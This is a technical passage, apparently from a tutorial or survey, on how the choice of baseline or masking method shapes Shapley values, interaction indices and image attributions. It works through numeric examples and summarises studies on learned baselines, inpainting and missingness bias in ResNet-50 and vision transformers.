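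The gap between marginal and conditional scores grows with the correlation between features. For example, the model $2x_2 + 3x_3$ has two features that both equal 1 in the input and follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are always 2 and 3. With a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional scores are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so both are 2.5 when the features are identical. Fumagalli and colleagues ran a simulation with four features, one of which had no effect on the target. At a correlation of 0.9, revealing that feature first changed the conditional value about as much as revealing any of the others first.

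The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Marginal and conditional fill-in both average over many runs of the model, but conditional fill-in also has to estimate a different distribution for each set of visible features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to compute the exact scores for one prediction. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. No such algorithm is known for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem.

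| Model | Distribution of the features | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, regression tree ensemble or linear regression | Independent | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| The same models | The rows of a dataset | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| The same models | Hidden Markov model | Fast | Fast | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble that classifies by vote | The rows of a dataset | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

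A hidden Markov model links the features through a chain of unobserved states, so it can represent many kinds of dependence. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues prove that the exact computation is intractable even with a single fixed baseline. A simpler fill-in method is therefore guaranteed to reduce computation for trees and linear models, but not for neural networks.

These results concern exact scores in the worst case, and analysts usually accept approximations. They can sample the orders in which features are added, or reuse computation across many predictions. For linear models with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues separate out the slow part of the conditional calculation, which doesn't depend on the input. An analyst can do that part once and then explain each further prediction with a few matrix multiplications. But for the simple models in the table, exact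 conditional scores are guaranteed to be fast to compute only when the features are independent. In that case, marginal fill-in gives the same scores without estimating a conditional distribution.

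## How the baseline changes interaction scores

An attribution method gives each feature one number, even when part of the output comes from several features acting together. In the running model, $f(a,b) = 2a + b + ab$, at the input $(3,2)$ with a zero baseline, $a$ alone raises the output by 6 and $b$ alone raises it by 2, but together they raise it by 14. The remaining 6 is the pair's interaction effect, which arises only when both features are present.

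For any set of features $S$, the interaction effect is the part of $v(S)$ that no smaller set inside $S$ accounts for. The inclusion–exclusion formula computes it:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The formula takes the output with all of $S$ present, subtracts the outputs with one feature of $S$ masked, adds back the outputs with two masked, and so on. For the pair above it gives $14 - 6 - 2 + 0 = 6$. For a single feature it gives the change from the baseline output when only that feature is present. Game theorists call $I(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. The effects of all the subsets of $S$, including the empty set, add up to $v(S)$, and Fumagalli and colleagues note that no other values have this property. The effect of the empty set is the baseline output.

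The Shapley value divides each interaction effect equally among the features involved:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

In the running example, each feature gets its own effect plus half of the shared 6, which gives 9 and 5. Occlusion instead adds the full 6 to each feature's own effect.

A feature's score can change sign depending on how much of the feature's interactions it includes. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a language model that rates the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative effect on its own, yet its Shapley value is positive because it has strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

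### Product terms

For a model with a product term $\beta x_i x_j$ and no larger products, the interaction effect of the pair is

$$I(\{i,j\}) = \beta\,(x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j),$$

where $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the baseline values. The model supplies only $\beta$. The two distances depend on the baseline, so the same product can look quite different from different baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
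|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 9 and 5 |
| (2, 2) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 and 0 |
| (4, 1) | 13 | −3 | 5 | −1 | −3.5 and 4.5 |

In each row, the baseline output and the three effects add up to 14. The coefficient of $ab$ is always 1, but the interaction is positive, zero or negative depending on the baseline. It is zero with the baseline $(2,2)$ because $b$ equals its baseline value. It is negative with the baseline $(4,1)$ because $a$ is below its baseline value and $b$ is above. So a negative score doesn't mean that the model contains a term in which one feature reduces the effect of the other.

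The rest of the product moves into the other effects. Expanding the model around the baseline $(4,1)$ shows where it goes:

$$f(a,b) = 13 + 3(a-4) + 5(b-1) + (a-4)(b-1).$$

At $(3,2)$ the four terms are 13, −3, 5 and −1, the same as in the last row of the table. The terms form a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function using its derivatives at one point. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that, in general, the interaction effect of $S$ is the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve every feature in $S$ and no others. Gradient-based methods that divide up these terms therefore depend on the baseline in the same way as methods that mask features.

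With three features, the baseline of one can create an interaction between the other two. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$, the effect of the first pair is

$$I(\{1,2\}) = b_3\,(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2).$$

At the input $(2,3,4)$ with a zero baseline, the only nonzero effect is the three-way interaction of 24, and each feature has a Shapley value of 8. If $b_3$ is 1 instead, the pair $\{1,2\}$ has an effect of 6, the three-way interaction falls to 18, and the Shapley values become 9, 9 and 6. The Shapley values sum to 24 in both cases because the output at the baseline is still zero.

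The new pair effect is correct, but it describes how $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact when $x_3$ is at its baseline value. Suppose a lender's model gives a bonus to applicants who have a job, collateral and a credit history. If the baseline applicant has a credit history but no job or collateral, adding both earns the bonus, so job and collateral appear as an interacting pair. If the baseline applicant has none of the three, the bonus appears only as a three-way interaction.

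### Interaction indices

A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ effects, which is too many to report unless $n$ is small. Interaction indices score only sets up to a chosen size and include the effects of larger interactions in those scores. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the common indices are all weighted sums of the same effects $I(S)$.

Three of them handle a three-way interaction as follows when the analyst wants scores for pairs:

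- The Shapley interaction index adds half of it to each of the three pairs.
- The Shapley–Taylor index adds a third of it to each pair, so the pair scores add up to the whole.
- Faith-Shap looks for the single-feature and pair scores that best reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs, a least-squares fit that Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, compare to fitting an additive model. The fit adds half of the interaction to each pair and subtracts a sixth from each single feature.

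For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, these rules give the following scores for the pair $\{1,2\}$:

| Score of {1, 2} | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index | 12 | 15 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 8 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 12 | 15 |

The indices divide the three-way interaction differently, but all of them change with the baseline because they combine effects that depend on it. More generally, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that every removal-based method, whether it scores single features or groups, corresponds to one way of writing the model as a sum of functions, with a function for each set of features. The choice of how to remove features determines these functions before any index combines them.

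### Reading the sign of an interaction

An interaction score averaged over a background set can still have the opposite sign from the coefficient. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction* that for a product with coefficient $c$, the average interaction over independent background features is $c(x_i - \mu_i)(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the means. A negative coefficient can therefore produce a positive score when one feature is above its mean and the other is below.

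In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that the interaction between smoking and a person's other features changed sign with body mass index. It added an average of \$7,198 to the prediction for smokers with an index of 30 or more, and subtracted \$8,804 for smokers below 30. Smoking still raises the predicted charges of the second group, but the interaction is negative because it raises them by less than it does for the average person in the background.

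Two models with opposite logic can give the same interaction score. Oh considers two features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model returns 1 if either feature exceeds 0.5. When both do, the interaction effect is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$, because each feature is sufficient without the other. The second model returns 1 only if both features exceed 0.5. When only the first does, the interaction effect is $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$, because the low second feature prevents the first from having any effect.

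To tell such cases apart, Oh also measures what the remaining features do without the feature being tested. If they reproduce at least half of the effect it lost, Oh classifies it as redundant, and otherwise as switched off by another feature. On trained models, this rule correctly identified about three quarters of the cases of each kind, while rules based only on a feature's own score and the interaction score could not separate the two kinds at all.

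### Baseline, marginal and conditional interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues compare the interaction effects that result from a fixed baseline, marginal fill-in and conditional fill-in. They use two normally distributed features with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, and the model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$, with and without the product term. In the formulas below, $\bar x_i$ is $x_i - \mu_i$ and $V_i$ is the variance of feature $i$.

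| Fill-in | Interaction without the product | Interaction with the product |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | $\beta_{12}(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$ |
| Marginal | 0 | $\beta_{12}(\bar x_1\bar x_2 + \sigma_{12})$ |
| Conditional | $-\sigma_{12}\left(\dfrac{\beta_2\bar x_1}{V_1} + \dfrac{\beta_1\bar x_2}{V_2}\right)$ | Both expressions above, plus further correlation terms |

The interaction scores from marginal fill-in and a mean baseline differ only by the covariance of $a$ and $b$. In the running model with the background rows $(0,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$, marginal fill-in gives an interaction of 1.67, the average of 6, 0 and −1. Using the mean input $(2,1)$ as a single baseline gives 1. The difference of 0.67 is the covariance of $a$ and $b$ in these rows.

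Conditional fill-in is the only one of the three that finds interactions in a purely additive model. The previous section's model $f = x_1$, with two features that are always equal, shows why. For the input $(1,1)$, revealing either feature or both raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so the interaction effect is

$$I(\{1,2\}) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5.$$

The model ignores $x_2$, so it cannot combine the two features. The −0.5 corrects for counting the same information twice, once for each feature.

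A model that really does combine the features gets the same conditional score:

| Model | Fill-in | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the product $x_1x_2$, marginal and conditional fill-in both give each input a Shapley value of 0.25, so comparing only the attributions would show no disagreement. But the interaction score is 0.5 with marginal fill-in and −0.5 with conditional fill-in.

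Enouen and Liu distinguish synergy, where features contribute something together that they do not contribute separately, from redundancy, where features carry the same information. Conditional fill-in combines both kinds of interaction into the same effect, where they can partly cancel. Enouen and Liu prove that neither Shapley values nor Faith-Shap can separate them afterwards.

The sign can also flip when the features are not perfectly dependent. For the running model and the previous section's table of four rows, marginal fill-in gives an interaction of 1.25, while row matching gives −2.75. The row-matching value is negative because revealing $a$ already identifies the input's row, so revealing $b$ too adds nothing.

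Oh tested a mild form of conditional fill-in on real data, replacing random background rows with rows that resemble the input on the two features most correlated with the one being explained. The share of each explanation due to interactions changed by at most 0.07, but feature rankings changed moderately, most for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude. In a simulation with correlated features, using random rows identified the truly interacting pair more accurately than using similar rows.

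To find out which inputs a program combines, an analyst should use a fixed baseline or marginal fill-in, even though these can create unrealistic inputs. An interaction score computed with conditional fill-in is evidence about the program only when the features are close to independent.

### The baseline with the fewest interactions

If the baseline determines the interactions, an analyst could try to choose the baseline that produces the simplest ones. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes this as the definition of a correct baseline. Under this definition, a baseline should remove every interaction that involves the masked feature without creating new ones, whether or not it looks realistic.

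One example is a network that recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the baseline only blurs the forehead, part of the pattern remains, and the formula attributes that part to the eyes and beak as if they formed a separate pattern. If the baseline paints all three regions black, the black shape may trigger a new pattern. Either way, the explanation contains more interactions than necessary.

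A small formula shows the first problem exactly. Take

$$f(x_p,x_q) = w\,(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

at the input $(3,4)$, where the output is $w$.

| Baseline | Baseline output | $x_p$ alone | $x_q$ alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ | $0.5w$ and $0.5w$ |
| (1, 1) | $2w$ | $-4w$ | $-3w$ | $6w$ | $-w$ and 0 |

With the baseline $(2,3)$, masking either feature makes the product zero, so a single effect accounts for the whole output. With $(1,1)$, four effects of up to $6w$ in size mostly cancel, leaving the output of $w$. Ren and colleagues call $(2,3)$ and its Shapley values correct, and $(1,1)$ and its Shapley values incorrect.

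When an effect is a product of factors of the form $x - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the correct baseline value for a feature, $m$ incorrect baseline values can turn that one effect into as many as $2^m$. If the analyst uses $b$ instead of $\delta$, the factor splits into two terms, $x - \delta = (x-b) + (b-\delta)$. Multiplying out $m$ such factors gives $2^m$ terms, most of which involve fewer features than the original product.

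Interaction scores can be far more sensitive to the baseline than attributions are. For example, the product of five features that all equal 1 has one effect of size 1 when every baseline value is 0. When every baseline value is 0.5, it has 32 effects of size 1/32, counting the baseline output. Each feature's Shapley value falls only from 0.2 to 0.194.

### Learning the baseline

Ideally, the method would choose the baseline $b$ that minimises the number of effects larger than some threshold $\tau$, added up over the data:

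$$b^* = \arg\min_b \sum_x \bigl|\{S : |I(S \mid x, b)| > \tau\}\bigr|.$$

This would require computing all $2^n$ effects again and again. Because incorrect baselines break large interactions into many small sets, Ren and colleagues instead penalise the effects of sets with at most $k$ features:

$$\min_b \sum_x \sum_{|S| \le k} |I(S \mid x, b)|.$$

Even this is too slow for images, so the practical version penalises how much the output changes when one feature joins a small group of visible ones. That change is the sum of the interaction effects between the new feature and every subset of the group, so the penalty tends to reduce interaction effects among few features. The method minimises the penalty by adjusting the baseline values with gradient descent.

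Early results for learned baselines look good. On 100 randomly generated formulas with yes/no features, the learned values were on the correct side of 0.5 in at least 98% of cases. On a set of formulas from earlier research, they were in 87% to 92% of cases. On another synthetic dataset, all the Shapley values from learned baselines were within 0.01 of the stated true values, compared with 83% for zero baselines, 73% for mean baselines and 66% for a conditional method.

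There was no ground truth for real images. Ren and colleagues took 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10, divided each into an 8-by-8 grid and masked random squares. They added up the sizes of the interaction effects in the masked image, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A lower ratio means masking removed more of the original effects and introduced fewer new ones.

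| Dataset | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline has the lowest ratio on both datasets. But the sample is only 40 images, and the learning procedure was designed to suppress interaction effects, so a measure that adds up those effects favours the learned baseline.

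### Whether simpler means correct

A more basic problem is that the synthetic tests assume that the baseline that activates the fewest interactions represents absence. Ren and colleagues used this assumption both to decide which baseline values were correct and to derive the correct Shapley values. The tests therefore show only that the learning procedure finds the baseline with the fewest interactions.

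The answer key also has odd consequences. One formula contains a term that is high whenever at least one of three yes/no features is 1, and the key lists 1 as the correct baseline for all three. If all three features are 1 in an input, masking them changes nothing, so they all score zero even though the term is high only because of them. For an alarm that goes off when any of three sensors detects smoke, this baseline would represent the absence of a signal as all three sensors detecting smoke.

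In another example, the model contains the term $-1.98\,x_6(x_4 - 0.94)$, and both features equal 1. The learned baseline gives $x_6$ a score of −0.06, and a zero baseline gives it 0.87. Ren and colleagues consider the positive score wrong because the term has a negative coefficient. But the positive score is correct for a comparison with zero, because when $x_4$ is 0, raising $x_6$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.86.

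The same model includes $1.15(x_5 - 0.91)$, for which the key gives a baseline of 0.91. Rewriting this term as $1.15x_5 - 1.05$ would not change what the model computes, but the formula would no longer show 0.91 as a possible baseline. No choice of baseline makes this term create an interaction, because it involves only one feature.

Applying the criterion to the running model shows what it can lead to. The model can be rewritten as

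$$2a + b + ab = (a+1)(b+2) - 2,$$

so the baseline with the fewest interactions is $(-1,-2)$. At the input $(3,2)$ it gives a single interaction of 16 and Shapley values of 8 and 8. This is a compact description of the formula. But if $a$ and $b$ are counts, such as a borrower's loans and credit cards, nobody can have −1 of one and −2 of the other. A trained network may also behave arbitrarily at such values, so an apparently simple set of interactions there would say little about how it treats real inputs.

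A linear model has no interactions to simplify, so the penalty for feature $i$ is the sum of $|w_i(x_i - b_i)|$ over the data, which is smallest when $b_i$ is the median of $x_i$. The median is a reasonable baseline, but here it comes from the form of the penalty, not from any principle about what it means for a feature to be absent.

Ren and colleagues also allow each input to have its own baseline, which makes the objective easier to satisfy for the wrong reason. If the baseline is the input itself, masking changes nothing, so every interaction effect is zero and the result is as simple as possible but explains nothing. Sharing one baseline across many inputs prevents this.

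Ren and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not rely on the answer key. They used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network, as the initial baselines. For one network trained on MNIST, learning the baselines reduced their distance to the original images from 2.33 to 0.43. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. The MNIST result shows that the objective can capture a real property of the network. However, a baseline that closely resembles the original digit can hardly represent the digit's absence.

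The criterion therefore works best for finding a short description of a model's behaviour. A reader who wants a specific comparison, such as with an approved applicant or healthy tissue, still has to choose that baseline separately.

### Finding simple interactions without changing the baseline

Later studies have often kept conventional baselines. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) measures interaction effects with mean baselines for tabular data and zero baselines for MNIST. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), from the laboratory that developed the learned baselines, prove that a trained network has relatively few large interactions under three conditions: very large sets of features do not interact, the average output rises as more features become visible, and confidence does not fall too sharply when features are masked.

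The second and third conditions concern the network's behaviour on masked inputs, so whether they hold depends on the baseline. A baseline with a higher output than the input violates the second condition. In the running model, the baseline $(4,2)$ violates it because its output is 18, while the input's output is 14.

Allowing OR interactions can also reduce the number of interactions needed to describe a model. The effects described so far are AND interactions, which require every feature in the set to be present, while an OR interaction requires at least one. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two features is present. With a zero baseline, describing this model takes three AND interactions, with effects of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. A single OR interaction of 1 is enough, so the baseline does not have to change to 1 as it did in the answer key.

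*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) both use a method by Li and Zhang that divides each output into two parts:

$$v(T) = \underbrace{\left[\tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T\right]}_{\text{AND part}} + \underbrace{\left[\tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T\right]}_{\text{OR part}}.$$

The method chooses the numbers $\gamma_T$ to minimize the sum of the absolute AND and OR effects. This is meant to simplify the description of the outputs without changing the masked inputs.

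Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, applied AND and OR interactions to image classifiers, language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. They used ten patches, words or phrases as the features of each image or text, which gives 1,024 masked inputs and 2,048 possible effects. The models averaged between about 10 and 79 large effects per input. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

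Reproducing 1,024 outputs from 100 effects is a real compression, although some of the simplicity comes from the method, which has twice as many possible effects as outputs and selects the combination with the smallest total. The effects describe the model's behaviour on inputs masked in one particular way. For text, the mask is a padding token or a chosen vector, and a different replacement would produce different outputs.

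Interactions among many features are also hard to measure reliably. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports that a little noise in the output can change them considerably. The inclusion–exclusion formula adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs to compute the effect of a set of ten features. If each output has an independent random error of 0.01, the effect has an error of about 0.32. Li and Zhang's method therefore also estimates a small noise term for each output and removes it before computing the effects.

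## Masking parts of an image

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 colour values. Any set of these values forms a picture, so an image model has no blank value to put in place of a hidden pixel. Attribution methods usually group the pixels into square patches or superpixels (irregular regions of similar colour) and treat each group as one feature.

Integrated Gradients gradually fades the whole baseline image into the photograph. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley methods replace parts of the photograph with the matching parts of the baseline, which leaves edges where the two images meet.

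| Stand-in | What it leaves of the hidden part | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour, such as black | The outline of the mask | Flat patches with hard edges |
| Average colour of the dataset | The outline of the mask | Flat patches, usually grey |
| Blur | Broad shapes and colours | Unnaturally smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | The outline of the mask | Coloured speckle |
| Gaussian noise around the original | The original, fainter as the noise grows | Coloured speckle |
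| Most distant image | Shapes, as in a negative | Extreme contrast |
| Inpainting by a generative model | Whatever the surroundings imply | Plausible new content |
| Dropping patches | The position of the gap | No pixels |

### Flat colours

A black or grey patch erases everything inside the mask, and the patch itself can also affect the prediction. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to pixels that already have the baseline colour.

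Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, distinguish three changes that masking makes to an image: it removes content, adds a new colour, and adds the outline of the mask. An attribution should measure only the loss of content. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes an image by sliding small filters across it. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. When they blacked out the birds in some photographs, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee eater as a kite or a vulture.

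To isolate the effect of the outline, they covered each object with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the mask into quarters and swapped the diagonally opposite ones. The scrambled mask has the same colour and area but no meaningful shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, going from the scrambled mask to the intact one reduced accuracy much less with black or grey than with their own masking method, described below, which conceals the outline. The network could apparently recognise these objects from their silhouettes, and the mask colours helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. An analyst who saw that the prediction was unchanged would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the surroundings.

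Making the fill harder to notice reduces this leak. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills hidden pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. In small photographs with half the pixels replaced, a network trained to spot the replacements made far more mistakes with this fill than with the same fixed value for every replaced pixel.

### Blur, noise and the most distant image

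*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four alternatives to a constant colour, using Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One is a blurred copy of the photograph, intended to remove information. But blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes.

Take a row of pixels that all have a brightness of 0.8 except for one dark pixel at 0.2, and a blur that averages each pixel with the one on either side. The dark pixel and its two neighbours all get a baseline value of 0.6, and the others keep 0.8. For a model that simply adds up the brightness, the scores are:

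| Baseline | Dark pixel | Each of its neighbours | Every other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blurred | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The model gives every pixel the same weight, but the blurred baseline concentrates the scores around where the brightness changes. In a photograph, this baseline produces higher scores for edges and texture and low scores for a clear sky, even if the model uses the sky's colour.

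Gaussian noise centred on the original has a similar limitation, since a little noise leaves the picture easy to recognise. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that partial changes like these measure only local sensitivity. A network's output may change little when a region is blurred or made noisy, yet still depend heavily on what the region shows.

Averaging Integrated Gradients over many such noisy baselines is similar to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image to get cleaner attribution maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests why the maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks this correlation, so the attribution spreads over the whole group.

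Uniform noise replaces each colour value with one drawn at random from the full range, which removes the original completely. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, a single draw lands within 0.05 of the true value about 10% of the time, and those pixels score close to zero by chance. Averaging over many draws removes this chance effect, but in a linear model it is equivalent to using a mid-grey baseline, so a mid-grey pixel still scores zero.

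The most distant image, the crude negative from an earlier section, avoids zero scores but still shows which half of the range each of the original colour values was in. A dark bird against a bright sky becomes a white bird against a black sky, with its outline intact. A network might recognise the bird in this baseline too, and then the attributions would not explain how it recognised the bird in the photograph.

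The article does not name a best baseline. Choosing the baseline whose map seems, by eye, to highlight the object best would be a poor method, because the network may not be using the object.

### Inpainting

Inpainting, the image version of conditional fill-in, replaces the hidden region with content that is likely under a generative model, given the rest of the picture. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) search for the regions whose inpainting most changes a classifier's decision. They report that inpainting gives more compact maps with fewer artefacts than blur or noise.

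Two findings about inpainting seem to conflict. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that classifiers recognised photographs about three times as often when the main object was blurred or greyed out as when it was inpainted away. But Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if a mask covers only a dog's snout, the generative model may draw the snout back in.

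The size of the mask probably explains the difference. If the mask covers a whole object, the fill-in is based on the surroundings and replaces the object with grass or sky. If the mask covers only one part, such as the snout, the fill-in restores that part because the rest of the object implies it. The snout then scores close to zero even if the classifier depends on it, just as a table column scores low under conditional fill-in when the other columns predict it.

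Inpainting suits questions about whole objects that have a natural replacement. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that remove tumours or replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The fill then works like the contrasting-class baseline described earlier, but keeps the rest of the patient's scan.

The larger the gap, the less the rest of the image constrains what a generative model fills in. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace the most important patches, but it stops at half the image because beyond that the generator often changed the prediction just by adding another object. Stable Diffusion also draws some fine-grained ImageNet classes badly, so the method excludes them.

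In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much the results of masking depend on the fill, the number and shape of the regions, and the network. They hid random parts of photographs and recorded the probability that the network still gave to its original class, averaged over all amounts of hiding. The five fills they tested ranged from the average colour to the output of a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion.

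| Choice | Typical variation in the averaged probability |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

A high class probability on masked images has been treated as a sign that the masked inputs are reliable. It is weaker evidence that the fill removed what it should have. If the mask covers a dog, a fill that redraws the dog also keeps the probability of "dog" high, and a fill that changes nothing would get a perfect score.

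### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the values that replace masked pixels rather than by the loss of information. Jain, Salman and colleagues demonstrated it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can hide a patch by deleting its token and running the network on the rest. This doesn't work for a convolutional network, which needs a complete rectangle of pixels.

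Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each made up of 196 patches. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

When half the patches were removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread over the 1,000 classes, as the photographs were. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, they were mostly unrelated to the picture, while ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or chose a related class.

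A photograph covered in black squares can reasonably be described as a "crossword puzzle". Balasubramanian and Feizi found further support for this reading. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 0.18 when they blacked out patches in random order and 0.34 when they started with the most important patches. Removing the important patches first should lower accuracy more, but those patches tend to be next to each other, while randomly chosen patches are scattered and form a grid.

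Jain and colleagues got much the same result when they filled the masked parts with other values, including the average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the masked parts reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. People could still roughly identify photographs that were blurred all over, so part of that improvement came from blurring hiding less of the image's content.

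The comparison between the two networks changes both the architecture and the masking method. When Jain and colleagues also painted the patches black for ViT-S, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The architecture therefore accounts for part of the difference in bias.

The effect of a mask also depends on how the network was trained, so a grey patch that strongly biases one network may hardly bias another. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training. The version with a modern training procedure, which alters the training images in many ways, often stayed confident in the correct class when average-coloured patches covered much of the picture, unlike the standard version.

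### Explanations under eight colours

Jain and colleagues then measured how much the bias affects explanations. Every LIME score depends on predictions for masked images, so they ran LIME with eight mask colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how many of the top-ranked patches the two explanations shared.

For ResNet-50, explanations made with different mask colors agreed little more than random ones, so switching from black masks to yellow ones would substantially change the explanation of the same prediction. LIME's random sampling may have added to the disagreement, since LIME estimated 196 scores per explanation from only 1,000 masked images.

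With dropped tokens, the ViT-S explanations are identical for all eight colours because the calculation never uses the colour. This agreement does not prove that the explanations are right, since a method that always ranked the patches from left to right would be just as consistent.

Better evidence comes from hiding the top-ranked patches and checking whether the prediction changes. For ViT-S, hiding patches chosen by the model's own explanation changed predictions much faster than hiding random ones. For ResNet-50, hiding random patches worked about as well as hiding those LIME chose.

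Dropping patches also has limits. Only whole tokens can be dropped, so when Jain and colleagues masked irregular superpixels, they had to drop every patch that a superpixel touched, which removed more of the image than they intended. The remaining tokens also keep their position codes, which together reveal the shape of the gap. A transformer could in principle use the outline of missing sunglasses, even though the input contains no black shape.

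### Retraining on masked images

If masked images are unfamiliar to a network, it can be trained on them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half the patches removed at random. Many more patches could then be removed before ResNet-50's predictions changed, and its LIME explanations became clearly better than random ones. ViT-S hardly changed, which suggests that dropping tokens had caused it few problems before retraining.

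Retraining ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and people who can access a model only through a company's interface can't retrain it. Retraining may also fix the problem only for masks like those used in training. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. It performed well on images with large grey areas, but for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths it still appeared to use the shape of the mask.

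### Changing how the network handles a gap

Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method, layer masking, gives a convolutional network something close to a transformer's ability to skip patches, without retraining it. It sends the mask through the network along with the image. At each layer, the method:

1. erases the hidden values;
2. fills a narrow strip inside the gap with averages of the nearest visible values, so that the filters do not react to a sharp edge;
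3. applies the layer as usual;
4. updates the mask, counting a position as visible if any visible value contributed to it.

The gap therefore shrinks from layer to layer. Near the end, where the network would normally average over the whole image, the method averages over only the visible positions.

| Masking method for ResNet-50 | Average accuracy, random patches | Match between LIME scores and the object |
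|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Grey | 0.24 | 0.08 |
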